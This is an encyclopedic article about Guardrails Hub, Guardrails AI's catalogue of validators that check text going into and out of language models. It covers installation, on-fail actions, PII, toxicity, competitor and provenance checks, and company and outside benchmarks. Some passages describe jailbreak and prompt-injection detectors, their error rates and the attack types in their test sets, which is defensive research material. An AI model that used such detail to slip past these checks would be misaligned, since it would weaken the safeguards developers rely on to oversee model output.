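# Guardrails Hub: Guardrails AI's registry of validators for language model applications

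## What Guardrails Hub is and how it opened in February 2024

Guardrails Hub is a public catalogue of validators, small programs that test the text going into and coming out of a large language model. Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company led by its co-founder Shreya Rajpal, opened the Hub on 15 February 2024. Developers find validators on the Hub and run them with the Guardrails framework, the company's open-source Python package, which dates from early 2023 and is named guardrails-ai. The company later began distributing validators from its own server, and in 2026 it moved them to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most Python software comes.

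### Why developers check model output in code

In its launch press release, which TMCnet ran as *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), Guardrails AI argued for such checks by listing things a competent person knows not to do. A health insurance agent does not give medical advice, a lawyer does not cite made-up cases, and a support agent does not recommend a competitor. When a language model does these jobs, the company said, somebody has to enforce each of these assumptions explicitly.

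A developer can write a rule into the prompt, but the model may not follow it, and a prompt that works today may stop working. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Enterprise Management Associates quoted in the company's release, noted that even minor changes to the underlying model can significantly alter its responses. A check in ordinary code sits outside the model, and the application can run it on every response.

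Validators work very well for simple rules, such as a list of banned words, which always produces the same result for the same text. But many validators are themselves machine-learning models and make mistakes. The developer is then using a second, narrower model to check the first, which may well be an improvement but doesn't guarantee that every error is caught.

### Validators, guards and on-fail actions

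A validator is code that tests a value against one criterion. *Validators*, a page in the Guardrails AI framework's documentation, calls the two possible results PassResult and FailResult. A pass normally returns the value unchanged. A fail can include an error message and a replacement value, both of which the validator's author supplies.

A guard is an object that holds one or more validators and runs them on a model's input or output. Guardrails AI (2023) described it as a "firewall-like bounding box" around the application when announcing version 0.2.0 of the framework that September. Version 0.3.0 added input checks in December. In *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.3.0*, Rajpal (2023) called them one of the features users had requested most.

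The developer also chooses an on-fail action for each validator, which determines what the framework does when the test fails. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* illustrates the options with a toy validator that looks for two swear words and the model response "damn you!".

| On-fail action | What the framework does | Result for "damn you!" |
|---|---|---|
| noop | Logs the failure and does nothing else | "damn you!" |
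| exception | Raises an error, which the application must handle | An error |
| reask | Sends the model a new prompt containing the error message | Whatever the model writes next |
| fix | Substitutes the validator's replacement value | "you!" |
| filter | In structured output (data with named fields), drops only the field that failed | An empty response |
| refrain | Returns nothing at all | An empty response |
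| fix_reask | Applies the fix, tests again, and asks the model again only if the second test fails | "you!" |

Automatic repair can produce text that satisfies the validator but is useless as an answer, such as "You!" in the fix row. Reasking may produce a better answer, but it requires another model call, and the new answer can fail too, so the developer limits the number of attempts.

Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends fixes and reasks only for simple uses. As an application grows, the company advises raising exceptions, because the developer's code can then handle each validator's failure differently. For streaming, where an application shows text to the user as the model produces it, the page lists only noop and exception as supported, although the company's notes for later releases describe some support for fix as well.

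### Before the Hub: validators inside the core package

All of this machinery existed before February 2024, when the validators moved to Guardrails Hub. In 2023 they were part of the framework, and a developer who had installed guardrails-ai could import any of them from the guardrails.validators module.

That arrangement was reasonable while validators were as simple as ValidLength, which tests how long a text is. It became less reasonable as the library grew. The December 2023 release added ToxicLanguage, which depends on a pretrained classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and OnTopic, which runs a classifier and can call an OpenAI model if the classifier is unsure. A team that only wanted to test the length of a string needed none of these models.

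In version 0.4.0, Guardrails AI moved its validators out of the core package and into the Hub. The company explained in *Migrating to 0.4.0*, a guide for existing users, that it did this to keep the core package small and quick to install. Developers would now install only the validators they needed. The change broke some existing code because import paths changed and the company renamed some validators.

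The old copies of the validators probably stayed in the core package until version 0.5.0, which would have given developers the whole 0.4 series to switch. *Guardrails-ai*, the security company Safety's copy of the release notes, lists "Remove Validators" under version 0.5.0, and Guardrails AI repeated its notice that validators had moved in the upgrade guide for that version.

Besides saving disk space, separate packages let each validator have its own author and release schedule. A validator inside the core package can change only when the framework does, and its author has to get code into the framework's repository. Those constraints would have made it hard to run a catalogue open to outside contributors.

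### The launch of 15 February 2024

The company presented the Hub during the opening keynote of the AI in Production conference. Rajpal, who had earlier built AI systems for self-driving cars at Drive.ai and for autonomous systems at Apple, set out her aims the same day in a blog post, Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024). She argued that unpredictable output had created a "trust barrier" that was slowing the use of AI in critical applications. She wanted the Hub to be a single place where developers could find validators, contribute their own, and combine them into guards suited to their risks.

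In the post, Rajpal named healthcare, finance and customer service as fields that would benefit, and ambitiously suggested that validators could check AI-assisted diagnoses. Her worked example tested for a capital letter, and the post gave no figures on any validator's accuracy.

Alongside the hub's launch, Guardrails AI announced a $7.5 million seed round led by Zetta Venture Partners. DBTA's *Guardrails AI Promises to Stop ‘Hallucinations’ Plaguing LLMs* names Bloomberg Beta, Pear VC, Factory and GitHub Fund among the other investors, along with individuals including Ian Goodfellow of DeepMind and Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI. The company planned to spend the money on its engineering and product teams and on product development.

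Guardrails AI said the new catalogue had 50 validators, "many" of them from outside contributors, but gave no exact number for those. It also reported more than 10,000 downloads a month and more than 2,800 GitHub stars, which users of the code-hosting site use to bookmark projects they like.

Those last two numbers are for the framework, not the Hub, which had only just opened. They are also rough measures of use, because automated build systems download packages repeatedly and a star takes one click. Still, interest was growing. Ecosyste.ms' *guardrails-ai/guardrails*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, records 3,111 stars on 22 March 2024, roughly 300 more than five weeks earlier.

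### How a developer installed a validator

Rajpal's post took readers from nothing to a working guard. The first part happened at the command line:

```
pip install guardrails-ai
guardrails configure
guardrails hub install hub://guardrails/regex_match
```

The first command installs the framework, including the Hub's command-line tool. The second stores an API key, a personal access code that the developer first had to get from the Hub's website. According to Guardrails AI's *Guardrails CLI*, later versions of the second command also included an option, on by default, to run validators' machine-learning models on the company's servers, and turned on anonymous usage metrics unless the developer opted out.

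The third command fetches one validator. Its address is hub:// followed by the publisher (here Guardrails AI) and the validator's name.

Python code does the rest. Lightly adapted, the launch example looks like this:

```python
from guardrails import Guard
from guardrails.hub import RegexMatch

name_guard = Guard().use(RegexMatch(regex="^[A-Z][a-z]*$"))

name_guard.parse("Sarah")   # pass
name_guard.parse("john")    # fail
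```

The two import lines load the guard class from the framework and the new validator from guardrails.hub, the module that contains the validators the developer has installed from the Hub. The next line builds a guard with one validator.

RegexMatch tests text against a regular expression, a notation for patterns of characters. In `^[A-Z][a-z]*$`, `^` marks the start of the text, `[A-Z]` stands for one capital letter, `[a-z]*` for any number of lower-case letters (including none), and `$` marks the end. "Sarah" fits because it is a capital letter followed only by lower-case letters. "john" fails because its first letter is not a capital.

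The pattern checks only the form of the text. "Xqzt" and a lone "S" would pass, but "Anne-Marie" would fail because of the hyphen and "José" because of the accent. How well a validator works depends on its criterion, which the developer writes in this case.

The example's code also set no on-fail action, and the default at the time was noop. So when "john" failed, the framework recorded the failure without raising an error, and a developer who did not inspect the result would not have noticed it. Guardrails AI acknowledged in *Migrating to 0.6.0* that this had confused new users, who could not tell whether their validators were working. From version 0.6.0, the default was to raise an exception.

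Developers could add a second check by adding another validator to the same guard. Rajpal combined ToxicLanguage with CompetitorCheck, which was given the names Apple and Samsung. A later version of the project's front page, Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai*, shows a similar pair tested on a sentence containing an insult and news of an iPhone. The sentence fails both checks, and the error message lists both problems.

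### What the install command did

Like `pip install`, the standard command for adding Python packages, `guardrails hub install` downloaded a Python package, in this case the one behind a hub:// address. But it first fetched a manifest from the Hub, a short file describing the validator. For regex_match, the package was guardrails-grhub-regex-match, according to the PyPI page for *uv-guard*, an independent tool that automates the same process.

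Next, the command ran a post-install script, whose location it read from the manifest. The script finished the setup for validators that need more than their own code, such as the files of a machine-learning model. The command also added an import statement so that developers could load the new validator from guardrails.hub.

Because of the script step, installing a validator ran code chosen by its publisher on the developer's machine. At first the command could ask for permission, but from version 0.5.0 it ran the script without prompting in most cases. *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies the mechanism as a code injection flaw.

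### In what sense the Hub was open

Rajpal called the Hub an "open-source platform", and the press release called it an open source product. That was partly true. The framework carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially. Browsing the catalogue and installing validators from it cost nothing. Anyone could submit a validator, though the Guardrails AI team reviewed submissions before publishing them. Developers could also write validators for their own use and run them in the framework without using the Hub.

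The launch instructions sent every user to the website for a key, and with version 0.6.0 Guardrails AI required one for all validators. Developers whose key was missing or out of date got an "Unauthorized" error.

The registry server that held the packages was also private, but it seems to have been added after the catalogue opened. *0.6.0 dev*, the set of code changes behind version 0.6.0, by the developers zsimjee, dtam and AlejandroEsquivel, includes the item "Installs from private pypi". Safety's *Guardrails-ai* has a matching entry for the same version, about publishing packages to a PyPI-style index belonging to the Hub.

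Guardrails AI applied the key requirement to every version of the framework from 0.4.0 onwards, including copies that developers had installed months before. The framework's open licence let those developers keep and modify its code, but the company controlled the server from which the code fetched validators and could change the terms of access at any time. In 2026, the company dropped the key requirement for installing validators with the move to PyPI, as its *Migrating to 0.11.0* confirms.

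## What the validators check and how they work

In November 2026 the Hub listed 65 validators. The catalogue page, Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub*, sorts them into eight risk categories: formatting, brand risk, etiquette, factuality, data leakage, jailbreaking, code exploits and invalid code. Etiquette covers toxic or impolite language, and jailbreaking means wording a prompt so that a model breaks its rules. One of the simplest validators, Two Words, passes any text that is exactly two words long.

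### Rules, small models and second language models

A validator's risk category shows what it checks for. Its cost and likely mistakes depend more on how it works, and most validators in the catalogue use one of three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Examples | Cost and speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Regex Match, Valid JSON, Valid Length | Almost free, with no model to download | The rule is narrower or wider than the developer meant |
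| Small machine-learning model | Toxic Language, Guardrails PII, Provenance NLI | A model download, then roughly 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per check on a graphics processor (GPU) or 0.3 to 0.7 on an ordinary processor (CPU) | The model flags harmless text or misses harmful text |
| Second language model | Provenance LLM, Toxic Language LLM, Politeness Check | An extra model call, usually a paid one; Provenance LLM took more than 4 seconds | The second model misjudges the text or replies in an unusable form |

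The times come from Guardrails AI's own tests of its PII, jailbreak and provenance validators.

The catalogue has tags for these mechanisms (Rule, ML and LLM), but applies them inconsistently. Only Secrets Present, which compares text with common patterns for API keys, has the Rule tag. Valid Length has no mechanism tag, and Ban List has the ML tag although it works by fuzzy search, which tolerates small differences in spelling. A few validators also depend on an outside service. Valid Address sends the address to Google Maps, and Endpoint Is Reachable makes a request to a web address to check whether it responds.

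### Format checks

Guardrails AI's *Regex Match* lists two modes for the pattern check used in the launch example. The fullmatch mode requires the whole text to fit the pattern, while the search mode requires only some part of it to fit.

Whether the validator searches within the text matters in the phone-number example on the framework's front page. The pattern there is three digits, three more and then four, with optional brackets, hyphens and spaces. Guardrails AI shows "123-456-7890" passing and "1234-789-0000" failing. A search would have passed the second number because it contains "234-789-0000", which fits the pattern, so the default is evidently not a search. The number "000-000-0000" would still pass because the pattern checks only the format.

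The package also depends on rstr, a library that generates random text to fit a pattern. So if the developer chooses the fix action, the validator probably substitutes a random string, which would be a bad way to repair a phone number.

Valid JSON tests whether a program can read the text as JSON, a common format for data with named fields. It doesn't test whether the values make sense, so an order with a quantity of -3 can pass. Valid Length tests whether the length of a string or list falls between a minimum and a maximum, regardless of its content. Developers can catch some bad values by adding Valid Range, which tests a number against limits, or Valid Choices, which tests a string against a list of permitted answers.

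### Personal information

Detect PII uses Microsoft Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data. The developer specifies which types to look for. In its documentation, Guardrails AI lists only email addresses and phone numbers. With that list, the validator would presumably not flag a patient's name.

Email addresses and card numbers have a recognisable form, but names and home addresses are harder to detect because the same word can be a surname or an ordinary noun, depending on context. In its own tests, Guardrails AI found that Presidio performed poorly on this unstructured PII.

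The company's later validator, Guardrails PII, combines rules with machine-learning classifiers. Rajpal (2024), in *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails*, announced it that December and listed names, addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card numbers among the types of personal information it covers. It can replace what it finds with generic placeholders, but it can still miss an unusual name or a description that identifies somebody without naming them.

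It is also slower than Presidio, taking 0.653 seconds on a CPU compared with 0.016, or about 40 times as long. A GPU cut this to 0.070 seconds. Rajpal wrote that the validator ensures compliance with data protection regulations, but its error rates, described below, are much too high to support that claim.

### Toxic language

Toxic Language runs the text through a small classifier from Detoxify, an open-source project. According to Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language*, the classifier gives a confidence score for each of seven labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. The validator fails the text if any score is above a threshold, set by default to 0.5, which the company says worked best in its experiments. A lower threshold catches more toxic text but also flags more harmless text.

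By default, the validator scores each sentence separately, and the fix action removes only the toxic ones. In one example that raises an error instead of applying a fix, the error message lists "You are a stupid idiot who can't do anything right" but not the harmless sentence before it. In full mode, the validator scores the text as a whole, and the fix action deletes all of it.

Sentence mode can miss an insult that depends on the previous sentence, such as "My neighbour keeps pigs. You'd fit right in." Full mode gives the classifier that context, but one nasty remark in a long, polite answer may not raise the score enough for the answer to fail.

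The documentation is inconsistent about the model and the default threshold. The Hub page lists toxic-bert and a threshold of 0.5, while Guardrails AI's walkthrough *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language* gives unbiased-toxic-roberta and 0.25. A sentence scoring 0.4 would pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.25, so developers should set the threshold themselves.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a toxicity test that can use Detoxify's unbiased model. AWS's *Toxicity* warns that the scores may be biased or unreliable, because what counts as toxic depends on culture and context, and that the test detects toxicity only in English.

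In March 2026 Guardrails AI added a version that uses a language model, Claude Haiku by default, instead of a classifier. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language LLM* describes the same seven categories and the same choice between checking individual sentences and the full text. The developer doesn't have to download a classifier, but needs an API key and must send the text to the model's provider. A language model may well be better at recognizing irony and implied threats, but the company's page doesn't compare the accuracy of the two versions.

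### Competitor mentions

The developer gives Competitor Check a list of names to avoid. The list should include every common variation of each name, according to Guardrails AI's walkthrough *Check if a competitor is named*, which tests the validator on a paragraph about banks. The validator catches "JP Morgan", which is on the list, but leaves HSBC and Santander in the text because they are not listed.

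The example list also contains an easily made mistake. It is missing a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance", and Python joins adjacent strings, so the list contains the single name "ChaseM1 Finance" instead of the two companies' names.

In the walkthrough's printed output, the validator only replaced competitors' names with "[COMPETITOR]", although the walkthrough describes the fix action as removing whole sentences that name a competitor. The bank paragraph still praises "[COMPETITOR], a fintech innovator" for its savings app, so a reader may be able to guess the company, and the application is still advertising a rival.

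The Hub page does not explain how the validator finds names. *preventing competitor mentions*, a lesson from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, builds a simpler version in three steps:

1. The validator looks for an exact match with a name on the list and fails the text if it finds one.
2. If there is no match, a named-entity recognition model picks out the people, places and organisations in the text.
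3. The validator compares each of these with the listed names, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). If any pair is similar enough, it fails the text.

The last step is meant to catch "JPMC" when the list has only "JPMorgan". It could also wrongly flag an unrelated company with a similar name.

### The apple example

An example on the framework's front page combines a competitor check and a toxicity check in one guard. The competitor check looks for mentions of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and the toxicity check scores each sentence against a threshold of 0.5.

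The first text is "An apple a day keeps a doctor away", followed by a sentence calling this good advice. The toxicity check passes it because no label scores above 0.5 for either sentence.

It is less obvious why the competitor check passes the proverb, since it contains the word "apple". The teaching version converts the listed names to lower case before matching, so it would probably fail the proverb. The Hub version must work differently. It may distinguish "apple" from "Apple", or it may use entity recognition to determine that this apple is not a company. The validator's ML tag suggests it uses entity recognition. "Apple trees need pruning" would be a better test, because the fruit is capitalized there too.

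The second text, "Shut the hell up! Apple just released a new iPhone", fails both checks. The competitor check flags "Apple", which is on the list and here means the company. The toxicity check flags only "Shut the hell up!", so at least one label scored above 0.5 for that sentence and none did for the sentence about the iPhone. Guardrails AI's *Competitor Check*, the documentation for the validator, shows the same pair of verdicts using a proverb about an apple falling from a tree.

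### Three ways to check provenance

A provenance check compares a language model's answer with its source documents to detect hallucinations, which here are statements that the documents do not support. It suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

The Hub's three main provenance validators all start by splitting the sources and the answer into chunks, turning each chunk into an embedding and finding the source chunks nearest to each part of the answer. They differ in how they decide whether those chunks support that part.

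Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* relies only on the cosine distance between embeddings. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The default threshold is 0.8, and any distance below that passes. This is very lenient, and the company's example lowers the threshold to 0.2.

The example has three short sources about the sun. A sentence restating two of them passes, and "Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun" fails because no source mentions Pluto. The validator tests only whether the sources support a statement, so it will fail a true statement that is missing from the sources and pass a false one that they contain.

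Distance is also a poor way to detect contradictions. "The sun rises in the west" and "The sun rises in the east" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

Provenance NLI uses a **natural language inference** model, which classifies whether a trusted premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *checking for hallucinations with natural language inference*, another DeepLearning.AI lesson, tries out a model of this kind from Guardrails AI. Given the premise that the sun rises in the east and sets in the west, the model labelled the hypothesis that the sun rises in the east as entailment (score 0.869) and the hypothesis that it rises in the west as contradiction (0.864). The lesson's validator fails both contradictory and neutral sentences.

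The lesson compares each sentence with its five nearest sources. The Hub validator uses only one by default, according to Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI*, so it may reject a sentence that combines facts from two sources. The company's own passing example combines two facts about the sun, each from a different source. The validator also has a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which can cut off long passages. Its default minimum confidence is only 0.3, so it can pass a sentence even when the model's confidence is low.

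**A judging language model.** Guardrails AI's *Provenance LLM* sends the text and the three nearest chunks to another language model, which answers yes or no to whether the chunks support the text. The default judge is gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. A good judge can combine facts from several chunks and recognise a paraphrase, but it can also make mistakes. If the search step picks the wrong chunks, even a perfect judge will reject a supported sentence.

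Developers can also choose whether text passes or fails when the judge returns something other than yes or no. By default, it fails. The company's passing example changes this setting to pass, so the text would have passed even if the judge had returned neither answer.

### Hosted inference

These models need memory and computing power, and a chatbot's users may not want to wait for a slow CPU. In July 2024 Guardrails AI previewed a service that ran some of the models on its own servers. In *Introducing Guardrails Server* (2024), the company promised free checks for profanity, PII, toxicity, gibberish and other problems in under a second.

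Users who opted in could skip the model download and did not need a GPU, but they had to send the text they were checking to Guardrails AI. This was a particular drawback for PII checks, because the text might contain the data the developer was trying to keep private. The application also depended on the company's servers, which could be slow or unavailable and which the company shut down in 2026. Developers who preferred to keep text on their own machines could still install the models locally.

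### The company's tests of December 2024

When Rajpal announced Guardrails PII and a new jailbreak detector, she also published test results for both. They use two measures.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

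F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For PII detection, it is usually more informative than accuracy. Most words in a text are not personal data, so a detector that never flagged anything could still have high accuracy.

Guardrails PII had an F1 of 0.6519 on a dataset that Rajpal called diverse, compared with 0.3697 for Presidio. That is a large improvement, but if its precision and recall were equal, Guardrails PII would still miss about a third of the personal data, and about a third of its detections would be false.

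The company later gave Presidio's recall as 0.3905 and called its precision good, but with an F1 of 0.3697, that recall implies a precision of only about 0.35. Averaging scores over different types of PII or a difference between the two tests could explain the mismatch.

Guardrails AI's jailbreak detector misclassified nearly one prompt in five, with an accuracy of 0.8147 and an F1 of 0.8152. Anthropic's model came close, with an accuracy of 0.784 and an F1 of 0.810, but it took 1.83 seconds per prompt, while the Guardrails AI detector took 0.054 seconds on a GPU.

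The F1 scores in this test are less impressive than they look. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard had an accuracy of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.666. If half the prompts were attacks, a program that flagged every prompt would get almost the same scores, so an F1 of 0.815 should be compared with about 0.667 rather than zero.

### The Guardrails Index of February 2025

On 12 February 2025 the company launched a broader comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, which covered 24 guardrails in six categories. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) presents it as a way for developers to choose between open-source and commercial products. The Index included the company's own validators, and one of them came first in every category, as the front page of the *AI Guardrails Index* shows.

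| Category | Winner | Score | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Detect Jailbreak | 0.81 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku |
| PII detection | Guardrails PII | 0.65 | Gliner PII |
| Content moderation | Toxic Language | 0.72 | Google's moderation service |
| Topic restriction | Restrict to Topic (Hybrid) | 0.93 | Another Guardrails AI model |
| Competitor mentions | Competitor Check | 0.67 | Google's entity analysis service |
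| Hallucination | ProvenanceLLM | 0.77 | Bespoke Labs' Minicheck |

The scores appear to be F1 throughout. Some wins are too small to mean much, such as Detect Jailbreak's 0.8118 against Claude 3 Haiku's 0.8101. The dataset is reasonably large, with 2,950 attack samples by Guardrails AI's count. But nearly half are role-play attacks and only two use glitch tokens (odd strings that trigger erratic output from a model), so the overall score is a poor guide to performance on the rarer attacks.

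For hallucination detection, Guardrails AI reported scores of 0.7662 for ProvenanceLLM and 0.7516 for Minicheck on a dataset of 693 samples covering seven types of error. ProvenanceLLM took 4.27 seconds and Minicheck 0.69. (The Index labels these times as milliseconds, but they are evidently seconds, as in the company's other results.) A chatbot developer might reasonably prefer Minicheck, which scored slightly lower but was about six times as fast.

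Competitor Check beat Google's and Microsoft's services by catching more mentions, though it also raised more false alarms. Guardrails AI found that it caught 82% of competitor mentions, while the other two each missed more than half but almost never flagged innocent text. That 82% recall and an F1 of 0.6653 imply a precision of about 0.56, so more than four in ten of its alarms were false. The company argues that missing a competitor is usually worse than an extra manual review. That is plausible for a marketing team checking drafts, but less so for a chatbot that blocks answers automatically. Competitor Check was also the fastest of the three, at 0.0066 seconds.

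Toxic Language scored 0.718, clearly better than Google's 0.596 and Microsoft's 0.512. The 0.718 is a maximum F1, the best result over a range of thresholds. Developers have to choose a threshold before they know the right answers, so they may do worse. According to Guardrails AI, the validator wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless texts. At that rate, if one answer in a thousand is toxic, it would raise about 34 false alarms for every toxic answer.

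The Index's results call for some caution because Guardrails AI won every category in a comparison for which it chose the categories, datasets and competitors. However, its *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* states that the company has released the dataset and code, which would let others repeat the tests.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have compared guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 samples from four existing datasets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, worked with NVIDIA to compare guard models on three open datasets and reported latency as well as F1.

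Studies like these can be indirectly relevant to the Hub, because validators such as Llama Guard and Shield Gemma are built around guard models. But the 2026 benchmark by Harsh and colleagues covers harmful content such as violence and hate speech, so it does not measure how well Guardrails PII finds names or Provenance NLI finds unsupported claims. It is unclear whether anyone outside Guardrails AI has tested those two validators.

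## Who contributed validators and who used them

Guardrails AI called the Hub a "community-driven effort" in *Guardrails Hub*, its introduction to the catalogue for developers. Outside companies contributed validators, and several third-party products can run them. But the catalogue stopped growing after its first year, and there seem to be no public figures for how often developers installed its validators.

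### Two ways to submit a validator

Guardrails AI's *Create a new Validator and submit to the Hub* gave authors two routes. The one for simple validators took two commands:

```
guardrails hub create-validator my_validator
guardrails hub submit my_validator
```

The first command creates a Python file with a template and instructions. The author fills in the test, and the second command sends the file to the Hub.

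The other route was for more complex validators, such as those that needed extra setup after installation. The contributor copied the company's validator-template repository from GitHub, wrote the validator there and registered it through a Google Form.

The core of a validator is short. A simplified version of Two Words could look like this:

```python
from guardrails.validator_base import (
    FailResult, PassResult, Validator, register_validator,
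)

@register_validator(name="example/two_words", data_type="string")
class TwoWords(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        if len(value.split()) == 2:
            return PassResult()
        return FailResult(error_message="Must be exactly two words")
```

The line beginning with @ registers the validator's name and the type of data it accepts. The first part of the name is a namespace, which identifies the publisher. The validate method contains the test.

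Guardrails AI's *validator template* repository also requires authors to list the packages and API keys the validator needs, document it, and write tests that run it inside a guard, with at least one text that passes and one that fails. The template's README shows the expected layout for the documentation, with the developer, date and licence at the top, followed by the intended use, requirements, examples and parameters.

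The Guardrails AI team reviewed submissions before publishing them, but it is unclear what the reviewers looked for. The repository's automated checks cover code style, data types and the author's own tests. The submission guide doesn't require a benchmark or a minimum accuracy, so a toxicity classifier could meet the written requirements by classifying two sentences correctly.

### Growth until late 2024

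The Hub opened with 50 validators in February 2024. By 8 November that year it had "65+", according to Guardrails AI's *Meet Guardrails Pro* (2024), which announced a paid product. Two years later it had 65. At its early pace, it would have grown to about 105.

The list changed a little. Guardrails AI added the language-model version of Toxic Language in March 2026, and at least one outside validator disappeared. When the company moved its validators to PyPI, it published the same number there. In July 2026, its PyPI account had 65 validators and 11 packages of other software.

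### Validators from outside the company

At launch, Guardrails AI said that "many" validators came from outside contributors. Each validator's page lists its developer, but the catalogue's main list doesn't. At least three validators came from other companies: Tryolabs, Sky Electric and Arize AI.

Tryolabs, a machine-learning consultancy, wrote the validator that restricts a model to permitted topics. The developer lists valid and invalid topics, and a classifier decides which ones the text is about, with a language model as a fallback. The validator is very similar to OnTopic, which was in the core package in December 2023, so it may be a renamed version.

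Tryolabs kept the code for its Restrict to Topic validator in its own GitHub account, and in June 2026 the validator still had the address hub://tryolabs/restricttotopic. After the move to PyPI, the package became guardrails-ai-restrict-to-topic. Guardrails AI's *Restrict To Topic* still credits Tryolabs as the developer but now has Guardrails AI's name at the top. All the new package names start with guardrails-ai, so they no longer help in counting outside contributions.

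The dates are not much help either, because some contributors evidently copied the README template and left its sample values in place. Tryolabs' validator has the same development date as the template, 15 February 2024, which was the day of the launch. It also has the template's validator type, "Format", although it checks the subject of a text and not its format.

In July 2024, Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, contributed a validator that compares a prompt with a small set of known bad prompts, ideally about ten, and fails the prompt if the embeddings are close enough. Developers can block other kinds of prompts by supplying different examples, without training a model.

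Arize also published test results, which the submission guide did not require. Guardrails AI's *Arize Dataset Embeddings* reports that the validator caught 567 of 656 jailbreak prompts, or 86%. It also flagged 14% of 2,000 harmless role-play prompts. Those prompts resemble jailbreaks, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary questions may well be lower. However, the 86% detection rate may be too high, since the validator's examples and the test prompts seem to come from the same dataset.

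Arize's validator was missing from the catalogue in November 2026. So of the three, only those from Tryolabs and Sky Electric were still there.

Developers can also publish validators without the Hub. One example is *guardrails african compliance*, a PyPI package that flags large sums in Nigerian naira and Kenyan shillings under anti-money-laundering rules. For instance, it warns that a transaction report is mandatory at 10 million naira. Its instructions give a Hub address in Guardrails AI's own namespace, but neither the Hub's list nor the company's PyPI account includes the validator. The author may have planned to submit it, or Guardrails AI may have turned it down.

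### How selective the catalogue was

Some of the 65 validators are trivial. Uppercase checks that text is entirely in capitals, which Python can test with `value.isupper()`, and Lowercase checks that it is entirely in lowercase. Packaging such a test as a validator does let a developer combine it with other checks and choose an on-fail action. But the number of validators isn't a good measure of how many hard problems the catalogue covers, because Two Words and Provenance NLI each count as one.

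Sky Validator is useful to only one company. Sky Electric developed it in May 2024 to block negative statements about itself, including criticism of its products, according to Guardrails AI's *Sky Validator*. Its MIT licence lets other companies adapt the code, but a validator that accepted any company's name would have suited a public catalogue better.

The Hub also gives Responsiveness Check the wrong description, "Ensure generated output is polite", which was copied from Politeness Check. Responsiveness Check is in the factuality category and, judging by its name, should test whether an answer responds to the question. The company repeated the mistake when it published the package on PyPI.

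Overlap between validators is probably a bigger problem for developers choosing one. The Hub has three for personal information (Detect PII, Guardrails PII and Presidio Gliner PII) and three with "toxic" in their names. Detect Prompt Injection and Prompt Injection Detector are also separate validators. The main list gives each validator a one-line description and some tags but no accuracy scores, so developers have to look elsewhere to find out which is best.

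All this suggests that the company curated the Hub lightly. It was apparently willing to publish anything that worked as a validator, which made it easy to contribute and left most of the selection to users.

### NVIDIA's integration

The Hub's most prominent integration is with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for controlling the course of chatbot conversations with rules that developers write in a language called Colang. Version 0.16.0 added support for Guardrails AI validators on 5 September 2025, according to *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.16.0* (2025), and Guardrails AI announced the integration on 25 September.

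A developer still installs the framework and the validators, but can then turn them on in NeMo's configuration file instead of writing a guard in Python. The developer first lists each validator there with its settings, such as the threshold for Toxic Language, and then chooses where to apply it. These lines apply it to the model's output:

```yaml
rails:
  output:
    flows:
      - guardrailsai check output $validator="toxic_language"
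```

NeMo receives a true or false result, which the developer's rules can use to decide whether to block the response.

NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* lists ten validators that NeMo recognises by name. They include checks for toxicity, jailbreaks, PII, competitors and provenance, and simple ones such as Valid Length and One Line. Nine are from Guardrails AI's namespace, and the tenth is Tryolabs' topic check. Developers can use any other validator by giving its Hub address.

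In its announcement, Guardrails AI (2025) claimed that a guardrails package can make a model's responses up to 20 times more accurate, but it cited no test. If accuracy means the share of correct responses, a 20-fold gain is possible only for a model that is right at most 5% of the time. The integration's real, more modest benefit is that NeMo users can use ready-made checks instead of building their own.

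### Other products and documented uses

TrueFoundry sells an AI gateway, a server that sits between applications and language models. Its integration uses four validators: Detect PII, Secrets Present, Toxic Language and Profanity Free. The first three can check both the user's message and the model's answer, while Profanity Free checks only the answer.

To save time, the gateway sends the user's message to the validators and the model at the same time. If the message fails a validator's check, the gateway cancels the model call. TrueFoundry says the delay is usually under 100 milliseconds. It left validators that call a second language model out of the standard bundle because they would be slower.

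The company acknowledges that these validators miss some sensitive data. A US social security number may get through on its own or in a sentence such as "My SSN is Y, please help me with my taxes", because the detector relies on strong contextual clues. Secrets Present works best on code and can miss an API key in an ordinary sentence. TrueFoundry describes the bundle as "defense in depth, not perfect prevention" and advises customers to add their own checks.

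Athina AI uses validators for evaluation, offering the Hub's checks for sexual or otherwise inappropriate content, gibberish and sensitive topics as tests that score a response 0 or 1. A developer can use these scores to compare two prompts or models. A wrong score then distorts the comparison, which is usually less serious than wrongly blocking an answer to a customer.

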